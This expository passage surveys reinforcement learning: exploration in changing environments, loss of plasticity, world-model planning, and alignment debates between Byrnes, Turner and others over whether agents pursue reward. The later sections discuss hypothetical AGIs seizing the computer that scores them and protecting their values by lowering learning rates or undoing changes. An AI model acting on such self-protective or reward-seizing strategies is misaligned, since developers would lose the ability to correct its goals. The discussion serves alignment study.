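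These rates omit constants, which can determine which algorithm has lower regret in practice. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) reports simulations in which one simple competitor had less than half of MASTER's regret.

### Why exploration can't stop

An agent will notice if the option it is using gets worse, but not if an option it has abandoned gets better, because it no longer observes that option's rewards. For example, a robot will find the old location empty if its owner moves the dock, but it may keep using the same dock forever if its owner adds a second, closer one.

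The fading exploration that makes SARSA optimal in a fixed environment is therefore unsuitable for a changing one. With two actions and a probability of $0.9/n$ of acting at random on the $n$th visit to a state, an agent tries the worse-looking action about once between its 100,000th visit and its millionth. If that action became the better one during that period, the agent would probably need hundreds of thousands of visits to get any evidence of the change.

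*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) quantifies this trade-off. It compares an agent's regret when nothing changes with its regret when an inferior option becomes the best one for a single period at an unknown time. Apart from extreme cases, the product of the two is at least proportional to $T$. An agent that tries the inferior option $N$ times in $T$ steps waits about $T/N$ steps between trials, so a change can go unnoticed for that long.

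The standard rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried options has regret of order $\ln T$ over $T$ steps in a fixed environment, so its regret can reach the order of $T/\ln T$ if the environment changes. For a million steps, ignoring constants, these regrets are about 14 and 72,000. An agent can balance the two at order $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 each, but no method can keep both below that order.

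Garivier and Moulines also simulated the standard rule over 10,000 steps. The first option paid 1 with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. The third paid 1 with probability 0.4, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability was 0.9. The agent found the improved third option quickly because it had rarely tried it, so the bonus was still large. But after step 5,000 the agent took a very long time to return to the first option. Without the bonuses, after 2,000 payoffs averaging 0.9, the third option would need 8,000 more averaging 0.4 to bring its overall average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 steps remained. Two versions of the rule that discount or discard old payoffs adapted much faster. As old trials count for less or are discarded, the bonus for a neglected option rises again, so the agent keeps checking it.

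Zhang (2026) points out in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that with less noise, an agent needs fewer trials to check an option's reward, but it still has to keep checking. Even if a single trial shows the exact reward today, the reward may be different next week. In a changing environment with traps, the agent therefore has to keep exploring, but permanent exploration will eventually lead it into a trap that destroys it.

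### Where the changes come from

Cheung and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions change independently of the agent's actions. This assumption is reasonable for the weather, or for a market in which the agent is a minor participant.

An environment that contains other learners can keep changing indefinitely. Suppose an agent playing rock, paper, scissors discovers that its opponent favours scissors, and it starts to play rock. If the opponent responds by playing paper, the value of rock falls from nearly 1 to nearly −1. If both players keep reacting like this, the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the copies of KataGo that their attackers trained against, which gave each attacker a fixed environment.

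In language model training, the reward can change when developers retrain the reward model on new human judgments. The critic's estimates are then based on the old rewards. However, the developers know exactly when the change happened, and they can rescore the stored answers with the new reward model. Stored data is harder to correct when the transition rules change, because it records where actions led under the old rules.

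Even in a fixed environment, an agent's own learning can change what its value function has to learn. A critic has to estimate the value of the current policy, and each new policy brings the agent into different situations, so the training data change too. If the agent plans with a learned world model, the concepts it assigns values to can also change. Changes in the agent's behavior do no lasting harm to tabular Q-learning, because the optimal values stay the same. The theorem by Gallici and colleagues does not establish this for neural networks.

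### Loss of plasticity

A constant learning rate keeps a table entry adaptable indefinitely, but this isn't true of a neural network. After long training on changing data, a network can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An agent must try an action to get evidence that it has misjudged it, but an agent that has lost plasticity may be unable to use that evidence, even when there is plenty.

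Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, first demonstrated the effect in image recognition. Using a standard set of images in 1,000 classes, they trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses. The tasks were equally hard on average, so any decline had to come from the network. It classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network or worse, at every learning rate shown. The result is an average over 30 runs.

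In a further test, the network learned to recognise five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, which should have kept it from forgetting them. At first it was more accurate than a new network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5 percent less accurate at 100.

Dohare and colleagues then used PPO to train a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The agent walked well until the first change and did worse after each later one. In another experiment the friction never changed, so the only source of change was the agent's own behavior. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant.

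A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the input is negative for all the current data, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect its output, so the gradient is zero and training stops updating them. Dohare and colleagues therefore proposed continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least useful units with new random ones. Each new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network has learned. In the test with 100 classes, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. Together with a slight penalty on large weights, continual backpropagation also kept the walking robot improving when the friction was constant.

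The results come from networks much smaller than a large language model. Dohare and colleagues noted that a systematic study at that scale would have been too expensive. They also noted that results in reinforcement learning can't be as definitive as in image recognition, because it is hard to separate an agent's ability to learn from its ability to find informative data. In a test with images of digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

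Similar failures occur in agents that act on learned values. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and a more advanced version, Rainbow, performed poorly on continual learning problems. Letting the units pass on negative as well as positive inputs reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still couldn't reuse their earlier experience effectively.

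Researchers don't agree on a single cause. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists dormant units, growing weights and a loss of variety among the network's features, and notes that they don't always occur together. It also describes primacy bias, in which an agent that repeatedly trains on stored experience uses its earliest experiences most often because they have been stored longest. Overtraining on them can impair its performance for hundreds of thousands of later steps. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two mechanisms. It addresses one of them, the weakening of gradients during training, with a method called Sample Weight Decay.

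*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that when PPO agents add random variation to continuous actions, the size of this variation also significantly affects how much plasticity they lose. Changing how much an agent explores may therefore change how well it can learn from what it finds.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions of agents in three simulated control tasks. On the two harder tasks, methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust, and their advantage grew with observation noise. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but helped prevent it in easier ones. In the most difficult settings, however, the main cause of failure was unstable TD learning. At every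 level of observation noise, resetting parts of the network worked better alone than with LayerNorm, so a remedy for divergence doesn't necessarily help preserve plasticity.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks with only linear units don't lose plasticity. But these networks can represent only linear functions of their inputs, so the paper looks for a compromise between linear and nonlinear units.

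### A world larger than the agent

Some researchers argue that an agent may need to keep learning forever even if the laws of its environment never change. The underlying idea, which Javed and Sutton (2024) call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't store the optimal solution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that such an agent should keep updating an approximate solution to suit its current experience.

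Suppose an agent can store only one number, its reward prediction, and it alternates between 1,000 steps in a region where every reward is 1 and 1,000 steps in a region where every reward is −1. The best fixed prediction is 0, which has an average squared error of 1. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the agent starts each visit with an error of 2 and reduces it by a tenth per step, so its average squared error is only about 0.02. With a shrinking learning rate, its prediction would converge to 0 and be much less accurate than with the constant rate. An agent that could store two numbers could learn the reward in each region and then stop learning.

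In 2023, David Abel and colleagues defined continual reinforcement learning as a problem in which the best agents never stop learning. Whether a problem qualifies depends on which agents are available, because a larger agent may be able to stop learning where a smaller one can't.

Even in a large world, permanent learning is worthwhile only if the near future resembles the recent past. If the agent in the example moved to a random region at every step, its recent rewards would not help it predict the next one. A learning rate of 0.1 would then give an average squared error of 1.05, slightly worse than always predicting 0.

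The hypothesis is also difficult to test. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, argue that existing test environments change in unnatural ways and don't faithfully represent a small agent in a big world. A long series of unrelated image pairs seems open to the same criticism, so networks may lose plasticity at a different speed in more natural settings than they do in such tests.

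Theorists often represent a big world by limiting the agent's memory or computation. *The World Is Bigger!* argues that such limits are arbitrary and hard to incorporate, and that they may reduce the benefit of making the agent larger. It proposes instead treating the agent as a computation inside the environment, so that the environment has more capacity than the agent however large the agent becomes.

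A further objection is that an agent can adapt without changing its weights. It could keep its last reward in memory and predict that the next one will be the same. In the example with long visits to each region, it would be wrong only once per visit. Its predictions would keep changing, but its value function, which takes both the current observation and the memory as input, would have converged. Developers of language models rely on this to some extent, since they usually freeze a model's weights before release and the model then adapts only to the text it is given. But a finite memory can't hold everything in a large world, so at some point the agent still has to choose between changing its weights and acting on outdated values.

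## Learning values while planning with a learned world model

After the owner moved the dock to the other end of the corridor, the robot vacuum cleaner had to revisit every position to correct its values. With a map, it could have found the dock once in its new place and then calculated the new values of A, B and C without moving. Such a map is a simple world model, which predicts the state and reward that will follow each action. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to plan.

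### The planning loop

A model-based agent simulates several plans and scores each one by its discounted predicted rewards and the discounted value of its final state. It then takes the first step of the best plan, observes what happens, updates its model and values, and plans again.

Looking further ahead makes errors in the value function less important. In an environment without randomness, comparing all plans of $n$ steps in a correct model is equivalent to $n$ sweeps of value iteration, which shrink the largest error in the values to at most $\gamma^n$ times its original size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten steps cut it to about a third or less. But each plan's score then depends on ten consecutive model predictions instead of one.

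*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with a learned model before every move. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers called a latent state. One network predicts the next latent state and the reward for each action, and another estimates the value of a latent state and suggests promising actions. A tree search combines these predictions. During training, MuZero compares a few steps of its predictions with recorded play. It moves its value estimates towards the rewards it received over several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. MuZero only has to predict what matters for rewards, values and actions, not what the screen will look like.

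The Dreamer agents use their world model mainly for training. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), their policy and critic learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates, starting from states in the agent's stored experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents the third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this version often outperformed other model-based methods and specialised methods without a model.

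Dreamer 4, one of the most capable published agents of this type, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They then trained the agent to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally let it practise inside the world model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and a diamond in 0.7 percent. The best imitation-only agent from outside the Dreamer series, which started from a large pretrained model, obtained the pickaxe in 11 percent.

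In the last phase of training, TD learning fits Dreamer 4's values to rewards that the agent predicts for imagined events. At best, the values can converge to the expected return in the imagined game, whereas MuZero's training targets contain actual rewards. An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to get a diamond. With Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 1 that far ahead is worth less than $10^{-31}$, so its values can't link the first tree it cuts down to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues therefore supplied much of the long-term direction by defining intermediate tasks, each with its own reward, and telling the agent which one to pursue next.

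### Experience the agent never had

A world model can provide information about values that the same data wouldn't provide directly. Young and colleagues show this in a theorem about discarding candidate environments before candidate value functions.

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its steering is normal or reversed. From a hallway it can steer into an alcove on the left or one on the right, and both lead to a room with a dock on the left. If the robot steers the wrong way in that room, it hits a wall and stays in place. The only reward is 1 for docking, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In the dock room, "left" is worth 1 with normal steering and 0.9 with reversed steering. In the hallway, both directions are worth 0.81 in either case, because both alcoves are worth 0.9.

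The robot has recorded a single move, in which it steered left in the hallway and arrived in the left alcove. Both candidate value functions satisfy the Bellman equation for this move, since $0.81 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9$ whichever alcove the robot reaches, so replaying the move with Q-learning can't show which candidate is correct. A model-based agent can rule out reversed steering, because that would have taken it to the right alcove. It can therefore plan a route to the dock in a room it has never visited.

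This advantage depends on the agent assuming that steering works the same way everywhere. An agent that considered every combination of normal and reversed steering in different rooms would learn nothing about the last room from the hallway. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

Imagining several steps in a row can help further. In one maze experiment by Young and colleagues, the recordings from the two-wall mazes covered only the cell furthest from the goal. Agents that practised on single imagined moves failed there, while agents that imagined ten moves at a time found the rest of the path. Models also beat direct replay of stored experience in larger mazes and in a puzzle with buttons, provided the puzzles were complex enough. In an open grid where the model had to memorise every move separately, it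 did worse than replay as the grid grew.

In one puzzle, the agent gets a reward only when signals reach the ends of all its pipes at once. With nine pipes, a random sequence of nine actions achieves this about once in 387 million tries. Surprisingly, some agents with learned models did better than an agent with a perfect model. The learned models wrongly predicted a partial reward when only some of the signals had arrived, which let the agents improve gradually. These agents were learning values for rewards that didn't exist, but in this puzzle the error happened to lead them towards the real reward.

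### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which dates from Kearns and Singh (2002), bounds how much a model's errors can change the value of a fixed policy. It measures errors in total variation, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If a robot moves forward 95 percent of the time and otherwise stays in place, a model that predicts 94 and 6 percent has an error of 0.01.

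Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them correctly, and its transition error is at most $\delta$ for every state and action. At worst, it mistakes a state worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ for one worth 0 with probability $\delta$, which shifts the value by $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The same can happen at every later step, so the largest error $e$ in any value satisfies

$$e \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma e, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

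With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 99 and the largest possible value is 100, so a model that is 99 percent accurate at each step could apparently be almost useless for judging a policy.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic, because the argument counts the same probability more than once. When an imagined future has already departed from the real one, it can't depart again. After $t$ steps, the predicted and actual distributions still overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$. This gives the bound

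$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

No smaller bound is possible. In the worst case, the agent is in a state that pays 1 forever, and its model predicts a probability $\delta$ at each step of falling into a state that pays 0 forever. The error then has the same effect as a lower discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Transition error $\delta$ | Classical bound | Bound by Lobel and Parr |
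|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Even the better bound allows an error of half the possible range at 99 percent accuracy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress requires training models differently, because better analysis can't help.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in predicted rewards matter less. If every reward prediction is off by at most 0.01, values in the example shift by at most 1. The survey also gives a version of the lemma with an extra term that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data. That version fits a real agent better, because there is no reason to expect the agent's model to be equally accurate everywhere.

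### Why planning finds a model's mistakes

The lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance. A planner searches for a policy that scores highly under the model, and a score can be high because the policy is good or because the model is wrong. If the model's estimate for any policy can be off by up to $e$, it may overrate the chosen policy by $e$ and underrate the best one by $e$. Lobel and Parr note that the loss from acting on the model can therefore be twice the bound for a fixed policy.

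Suppose a robot can take 1,000 routes to its dock, and its model is right about all but one. The model wrongly predicts that this route, which leads through a closed glass door, is the shortest. A robot that picked routes at random would hit the door once in 1,000 trips on average, but one that plans the shortest route will hit it on its first trip. Comparing more routes makes the robot more likely to choose the faulty one. If it compared only ten random routes, it would have a 1 percent chance of including the faulty route, but if it compares all 1,000, it is certain to choose it. The same bias makes the largest of many noisy estimates too high, and a planner may compare far more plans than Q-learning compares actions.

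When the robot hits the door, it can correct its model. As with value estimates, experience tends to remove errors that make a plan look too good, but not those that make one look too bad. An agent can't benefit from this correction if the faulty plan leads into a trap, or if, like Dreamer 4 in training, it never acts in the real environment.

As a safeguard, Hafner and colleagues penalised the policy for departing from a frozen copy that imitates human players. They also trained the agent to imitate recordings of successful play, but left those recordings out of the data for predicting events so that the model wouldn't predict success too often.

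Jinke He and colleagues tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts the rewards of unfamiliar behavior. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the models' predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. For the agents' own policies, predictions were accurate over a few steps but got worse with each additional step, up to the five or ten steps covered in training. Errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A deeper search would not have helped, because the models' predictions were too inaccurate to identify those policies as good.

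They then removed the policy's suggestions from the search and replaced the learned values with random continuations inside the model. This free search balanced the pole to some extent, though much less well than it did with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two tasks.

MuZero normally avoids the problem by staying close to what it already does. To decide which action to examine next, its search adds a bonus to each action's estimated value:

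$$c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the policy gives the action, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries across all actions, and $c$ is about 1.25. When $N = 50$, an action with $P = 0.9$ that the search has tried 40 times still gets a bonus of 0.19, while an untried action with $P = 0.001$ gets 0.009. The search therefore spends its time where the model is most accurate. It also leaves the most unusual plans untried, so the agent is less likely to discover that one of them is better than it seems.

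He and colleagues tested only one algorithm, in three environments without randomness, and caution against applying their conclusions to other kinds of model. Dreamer 4's model, which has to predict whole images, did better with unfamiliar behavior. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version whose data included video of two unusual regions of the game but not the actions players took there. This version still achieved about three quarters or more of the improvement that recorded actions would have brought. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in a player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

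### Byrnes's design for an AGI

Like MuZero, the AGI that Byrnes described in *My AGI Threat Model* has a world model, a planner and a value function. A separate piece of code, the reward calculator, produces the reward. Byrnes considers this design likely partly because he thinks the human brain works similarly. He explains it at greater length in a series on "brain-like" AGI. The most relevant post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, was last revised in January 2026.

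In this design, the world model develops concepts, and the value function assigns values to them. For example, Byrnes considers the idea "differentiate both sides of the equation." An agent that learns this idea in a conversation has to find out when it is useful, so its value function must assign the idea a value and adjust it. Values also let the agent divide a problem into parts. If inventing a better microscope has a high value and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make it possible, inventing a smaller laser should acquire a high value too. Byrnes therefore assumes that the model, the planner and the value function all start from random weights and keep learning after deployment.

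An agent that plans with a learned world model uses its value function to choose actions, so the value function has more influence than the critic had in the CoinRun agents, which ran past the point their critic rated highest. *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that human values work like this, and that developers might align a similar AGI by reading and editing its critic. A commenter objected that heroin would excite his reward system, yet he doesn't want it. The post's author replied that a person who thinks ahead also imagines withdrawal and ruin, which the critic rates very badly. On this account, the rating of a plan depends on both the learned values and the consequences the planner imagines.

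### Why the values might not settle on summed reward

Byrnes's first reason is that the value function and the reward calculator have different inputs. For example, some pattern in the agent's sensory input might produce reward, but an agent that has no concept of the pattern can't want it or plan to bring it about. Different inputs are an obstacle to accurate predictions when the agent's concepts leave out what the reward depends on, as they must early in training, when the agent has hardly any concepts. Different inputs alone don't prevent accurate predictions, since a critic that sees only the screen could in principle learn the value of a coin.

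Several value functions can also fit the same past rewards, as in CoinRun. An agent that has been caught every time it lied can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes considers this especially serious for an AGI because it will keep thinking of new plans. In *The technical alignment problem*, he writes that new ideas are "exactly where the value function is most out on a limb".

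Another difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out what caused an unexpected reward and changing the value of that cause. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches him, but he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and becomes wary of Jessa instead. If the punch has a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of meeting Jessa falls from 0 to −0.5. One peaceful meeting would raise it to −0.25, and more would bring it close to 0. But if he avoids Jessa, he will never have those meetings, so the mistake can be permanent.

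Byrnes's 2021 post also argues that a reward function can produce competing desires, such as wanting to eat candy and wanting to stay healthy. A value function that correctly adds up all future rewards avoids this problem because it gives each plan a single number. The problem arises if the strength of a desire depends on the moment. Suppose candy has a value of 3 when the agent is hungry and 1 when it isn't, and staying healthy always has a value of 2. A hungry agent eats candy. Later, when it isn't hungry, it throws all the candy away and makes sure it can't buy more. It can then no longer act on its desire for candy, even if the designers wanted a balance. The revised list of problems no longer has a separate entry for competing desires, but it discusses agents that want to change their own motivations.

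Finally, the concepts themselves can change meaning, which Byrnes calls an ontological crisis. Suppose an AGI values doing what its programmer wants, and at first models her as having one consistent set of wishes. It later learns that she has conflicting goals that depend on the situation. What she asks for, what she usually does and what she would choose after reflection are now three separate concepts. If they always coincided in the past, the reward history doesn't determine how to divide the old value among them. This problem can arise even if the environment and the reward calculator haven't changed. Byrnes adds that it could come after years of good behavior, for instance when the AGI reads a philosophy book.

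Dreamer 4 largely avoids this problem during its practice phase, because Hafner and colleagues freeze the network that represents the game while they train the values. Byrnes's AGI can't do the same if it has to keep improving its understanding of the world.

These arguments show how values could go wrong but not how often they would. Nobody has built the AGI that Byrnes describes, and the everyday human mistakes he offers as evidence only make the problems plausible.

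### Whether an AGI would keep learning

In the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, Demski doubted that developers would build an AGI whose weights keep changing. He argued that even reinforcement learning was now done mainly on fixed data. In his view, developers had concluded from the language model GPT-3 that a system trained on varied enough data would learn how to learn, and could then pick up new ideas from a conversation without changing its weights. A separate memory could preserve those ideas. He found Byrnes's points about adjusting values and dividing problems into parts more interesting, but thought that new network designs might handle these too.

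Demski also questioned whether a neural network would assign a value to each concept separately. He expected it to produce one value from its entire internal state. Byrnes accepted that his wording suited more brain-like networks. But he maintained that "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" and "she is writing down funny symbols" could have different values even if they describe the same camera image.

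They still disagreed about continual learning. Byrnes acknowledged that many reasonable people shared Demski's view, but he doubted that a larger successor to GPT-3 could do everything expected of an AGI without updating its weights. Practice has so far been closer to Demski's prediction, though this doesn't settle whether an AGI would need to update its weights. Developers still usually freeze language models before release, and Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of recordings.

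Freezing the weights would prevent new credit-assignment errors from changing the value function after release. But an agent that learns from its context can still change its concepts, including its understanding of what its programmer wants. The frozen value function would then have to evaluate plans that involve the new concepts, and later rewards could not correct it.

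## Whether a planning agent would come to pursue reward itself

An AGI could learn the concept of its own reward. By reading about machine learning, it could work out that some code scores its behavior and that the scores change its values. It could then imagine plans that raise the score without any useful work, such as taking over the computer that calculates it. Its value function would rate those plans like any others, and alignment researchers disagree about how high the rating would be.

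Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather have someone press its reward button in a dirty room than clean the room without reward. If clean rooms and rewards always occurred together in training, we can't tell from the training record whether the robot has this preference.

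### A drug on the other side of the world

Turner asks what would follow if the convergence theorems applied to people. Suppose a drug is extremely rewarding but available only on the other side of the world. Value iteration would propagate the drug's high value back to the person's home. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying at home for a reward of 1 per step is worth 100. A single reward of 1,000 on the 200th step of a journey is worth about 135, even if no reward follows it. The optimal policy is to leave at once, so a learning algorithm certain to converge would make everyone an addict.

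Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the learner tries every action infinitely often, and nothing forces real learners to do that. A person would have to take the drug infinitely often, and most people never take it. Turner draws the same conclusion about wireheading. An agent that never seizes its reward signal never learns how rewarding that would be, so the convergence theorems give no reason to expect it to want to.

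This argument is correct for agents that learn values only from their own experience. It is less convincing for agents that plan, because value iteration doesn't require trying actions. An agent whose world model correctly predicted the drug's effect on its reward could calculate the value of taking the drug without ever having taken it.

Turner also argues that reward causes training to strengthen whatever processing led to the rewarded action. When a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a can, that processing concerns trash, cans and arm movements, so the robot comes to care about those things. If it later learns that a button triggers these updates, it has no obvious reason to press it, because pressing would only make it more inclined to press again and would not put any trash away.

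Turner considers the suggestion that early thoughts about reward might get strengthened too, and replies that if the robot had always worked in a blue room, nobody would expect it to end up caring about blue walls. The CoinRun results make this comparison less reassuring, since the critic there did assign high values to a wall. An agent could come to value anything that is always present when it gets reward, and that includes reward itself. Turner partly accepts this. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could be strengthened by all of them, while thoughts about mazes would be strengthened only by mazes.

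He rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't generally pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with it. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for obtaining reward.

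Human behavior doesn't clearly support either side. Turner thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to value it as a secondary, weaker motive. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, which by his own definition is a reward optimizer's choice.

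### How far the argument reaches

On 18 September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and the older REINFORCE. These algorithms make rewarded actions more likely without building a world model to plan with. Turner had originally written that he had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, though the design would affect which values an agent developed. With the note, he no longer claims that the essay settles what the AGI in Byrnes's design would do.

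The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that the claim fails even within those limits, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does its own learning. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then freezes the network and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one and gets no reward, as Turner would predict.

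Now suppose the network has a memory, sees its past rewards as input, and trains while the levers swap repeatedly. After training, the experimenter freezes its weights and swaps the levers again. In Branwen's illustration, the network pulls the wrong lever about five times, gets nothing, and switches to the other. Neither lever stayed good for long during training, so the network learned to track reward rather than favor a particular lever. An agent that trains in a constantly changing environment may therefore be more likely to pursue reward than one with a single fixed task. The example doesn't show that the network would choose reward over completing its task, because here its task is to obtain reward.

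### Avoiding experiences that would change one's values

Byrnes defends a narrower claim than Turner's. In the discussion of the essay, he said he would have written about a specific class of model-based agents, including people, and would have claimed only that they won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Byrnes's argument starts early in training, when reward and task completion nearly always coincide. The agent might come to want the task done, the reward, or some mix of the two, and he considers it hard to predict which. If it mostly wants the task done, then as it becomes more capable, it learns that certain experiences would change what it wants. It can then avoid those experiences, because it would stop doing the task if it stopped caring about it.

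Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, calls this deliberate incomplete exploration and gives his own avoidance of cigarettes as an example. Suppose a person rates taking a drug at −5, the actual reward would be 10, and the learning rate is 0.5. One dose would raise the rating to $-5 + 0.5 \times 15 = 2.5$, after which the person would want the drug. But the person decides whether to take the first dose using the current rating of −5, and so avoids it. Accurate knowledge of the drug need not raise that rating, since a pharmacologist can know exactly what heroin does to the brain and be more determined not to try it as a result.

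In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes classifies avoiding addictive drugs as goal misgeneralization. The drug would produce a high reward, but the person's value function assigns it a low value, and the person acts on that value. Some people also change their future rewards to fit their present values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Most people approve of this, but they are judging from the agent's position, and a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent overriding it.

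An AGI would have more direct ways to control changes to its values than people do, since software is easier to edit than a brain. Byrnes mentions that it could lower its own learning rates, build a successor whose values don't update, or inspect each change to its values and undo the ones it disliked.

Byrnes expects most AGIs to want to protect their values because of instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different goals benefit from some of the same means. One of these means is keeping their current goals. For example, someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the campaign would collapse. Byrnes regards this as a very strong default that allows exceptions. People often welcome the way their values change with age. An agent could have other desires that favour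 change, or be unable to prevent a change it doesn't want.

One reader doubted that the human example applies to a far more capable agent. He thought ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, but that such an agent would.

Whether an agent avoids its reward button also depends on when the agent first discovers it. An agent that pressed the button by accident before it understood the consequences would press it again, and this could become a habit. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

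### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner illustrated the effect of foresight with an agent that had received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it found. A maze now contains a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. He argued that a reflective agent could stay out of the maze, because eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that looks for blueberries and picks fewer raspberries.

Some added details make the choice calculable. Suppose the agent can stay in a field and pick one raspberry at every step forever, or walk through the maze for three steps, eat the blueberry on the fourth and receive nothing afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the field brings a return of 10 and the maze $0.9^3 \times 100 = 72.9$. What the agent does depends on how it scores an imagined plan:

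| Method of scoring | Field | Maze | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values (1 per raspberry, 0 per blueberry) | 10 | 0 | Field |
| Correctly predicted reward | 10 | 72.9 | Maze |
| Predicted reward, expecting none from blueberries | 10 | 0 | Field |

Two of these agents stay in the field, one because it is misinformed about the blueberry's reward and the other because it scores plans by its present values. If both were told the true reward, the misinformed agent would enter the maze. The other would stay in the field and might even become more careful. If a blueberry grew beside the path and took no time to pick, an agent with those same values but no foresight would be indifferent to it, while one that foresaw that picking it would make it lose interest in raspberries would leave it alone.

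Jacob Cannell, another participant in the discussion, objected that Turner had combined two abilities that don't belong together. An agent that can predict how a reward will change its values must be able to predict the reward, and in his view any sensible model-based agent would then pursue it. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that needs less data, would get the blueberry. Another participant replied that a learned value function would still steer such an agent, and that this function needn't match the reward. Cannell answered that EfficientZero has a learned value function too. When its search finds a plan with a high predicted reward, training raises the learned values to match. He added that if such agents avoided every plan that would change their values, they could never improve, because each newly discovered good plan would change their values, as the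 blueberry would.

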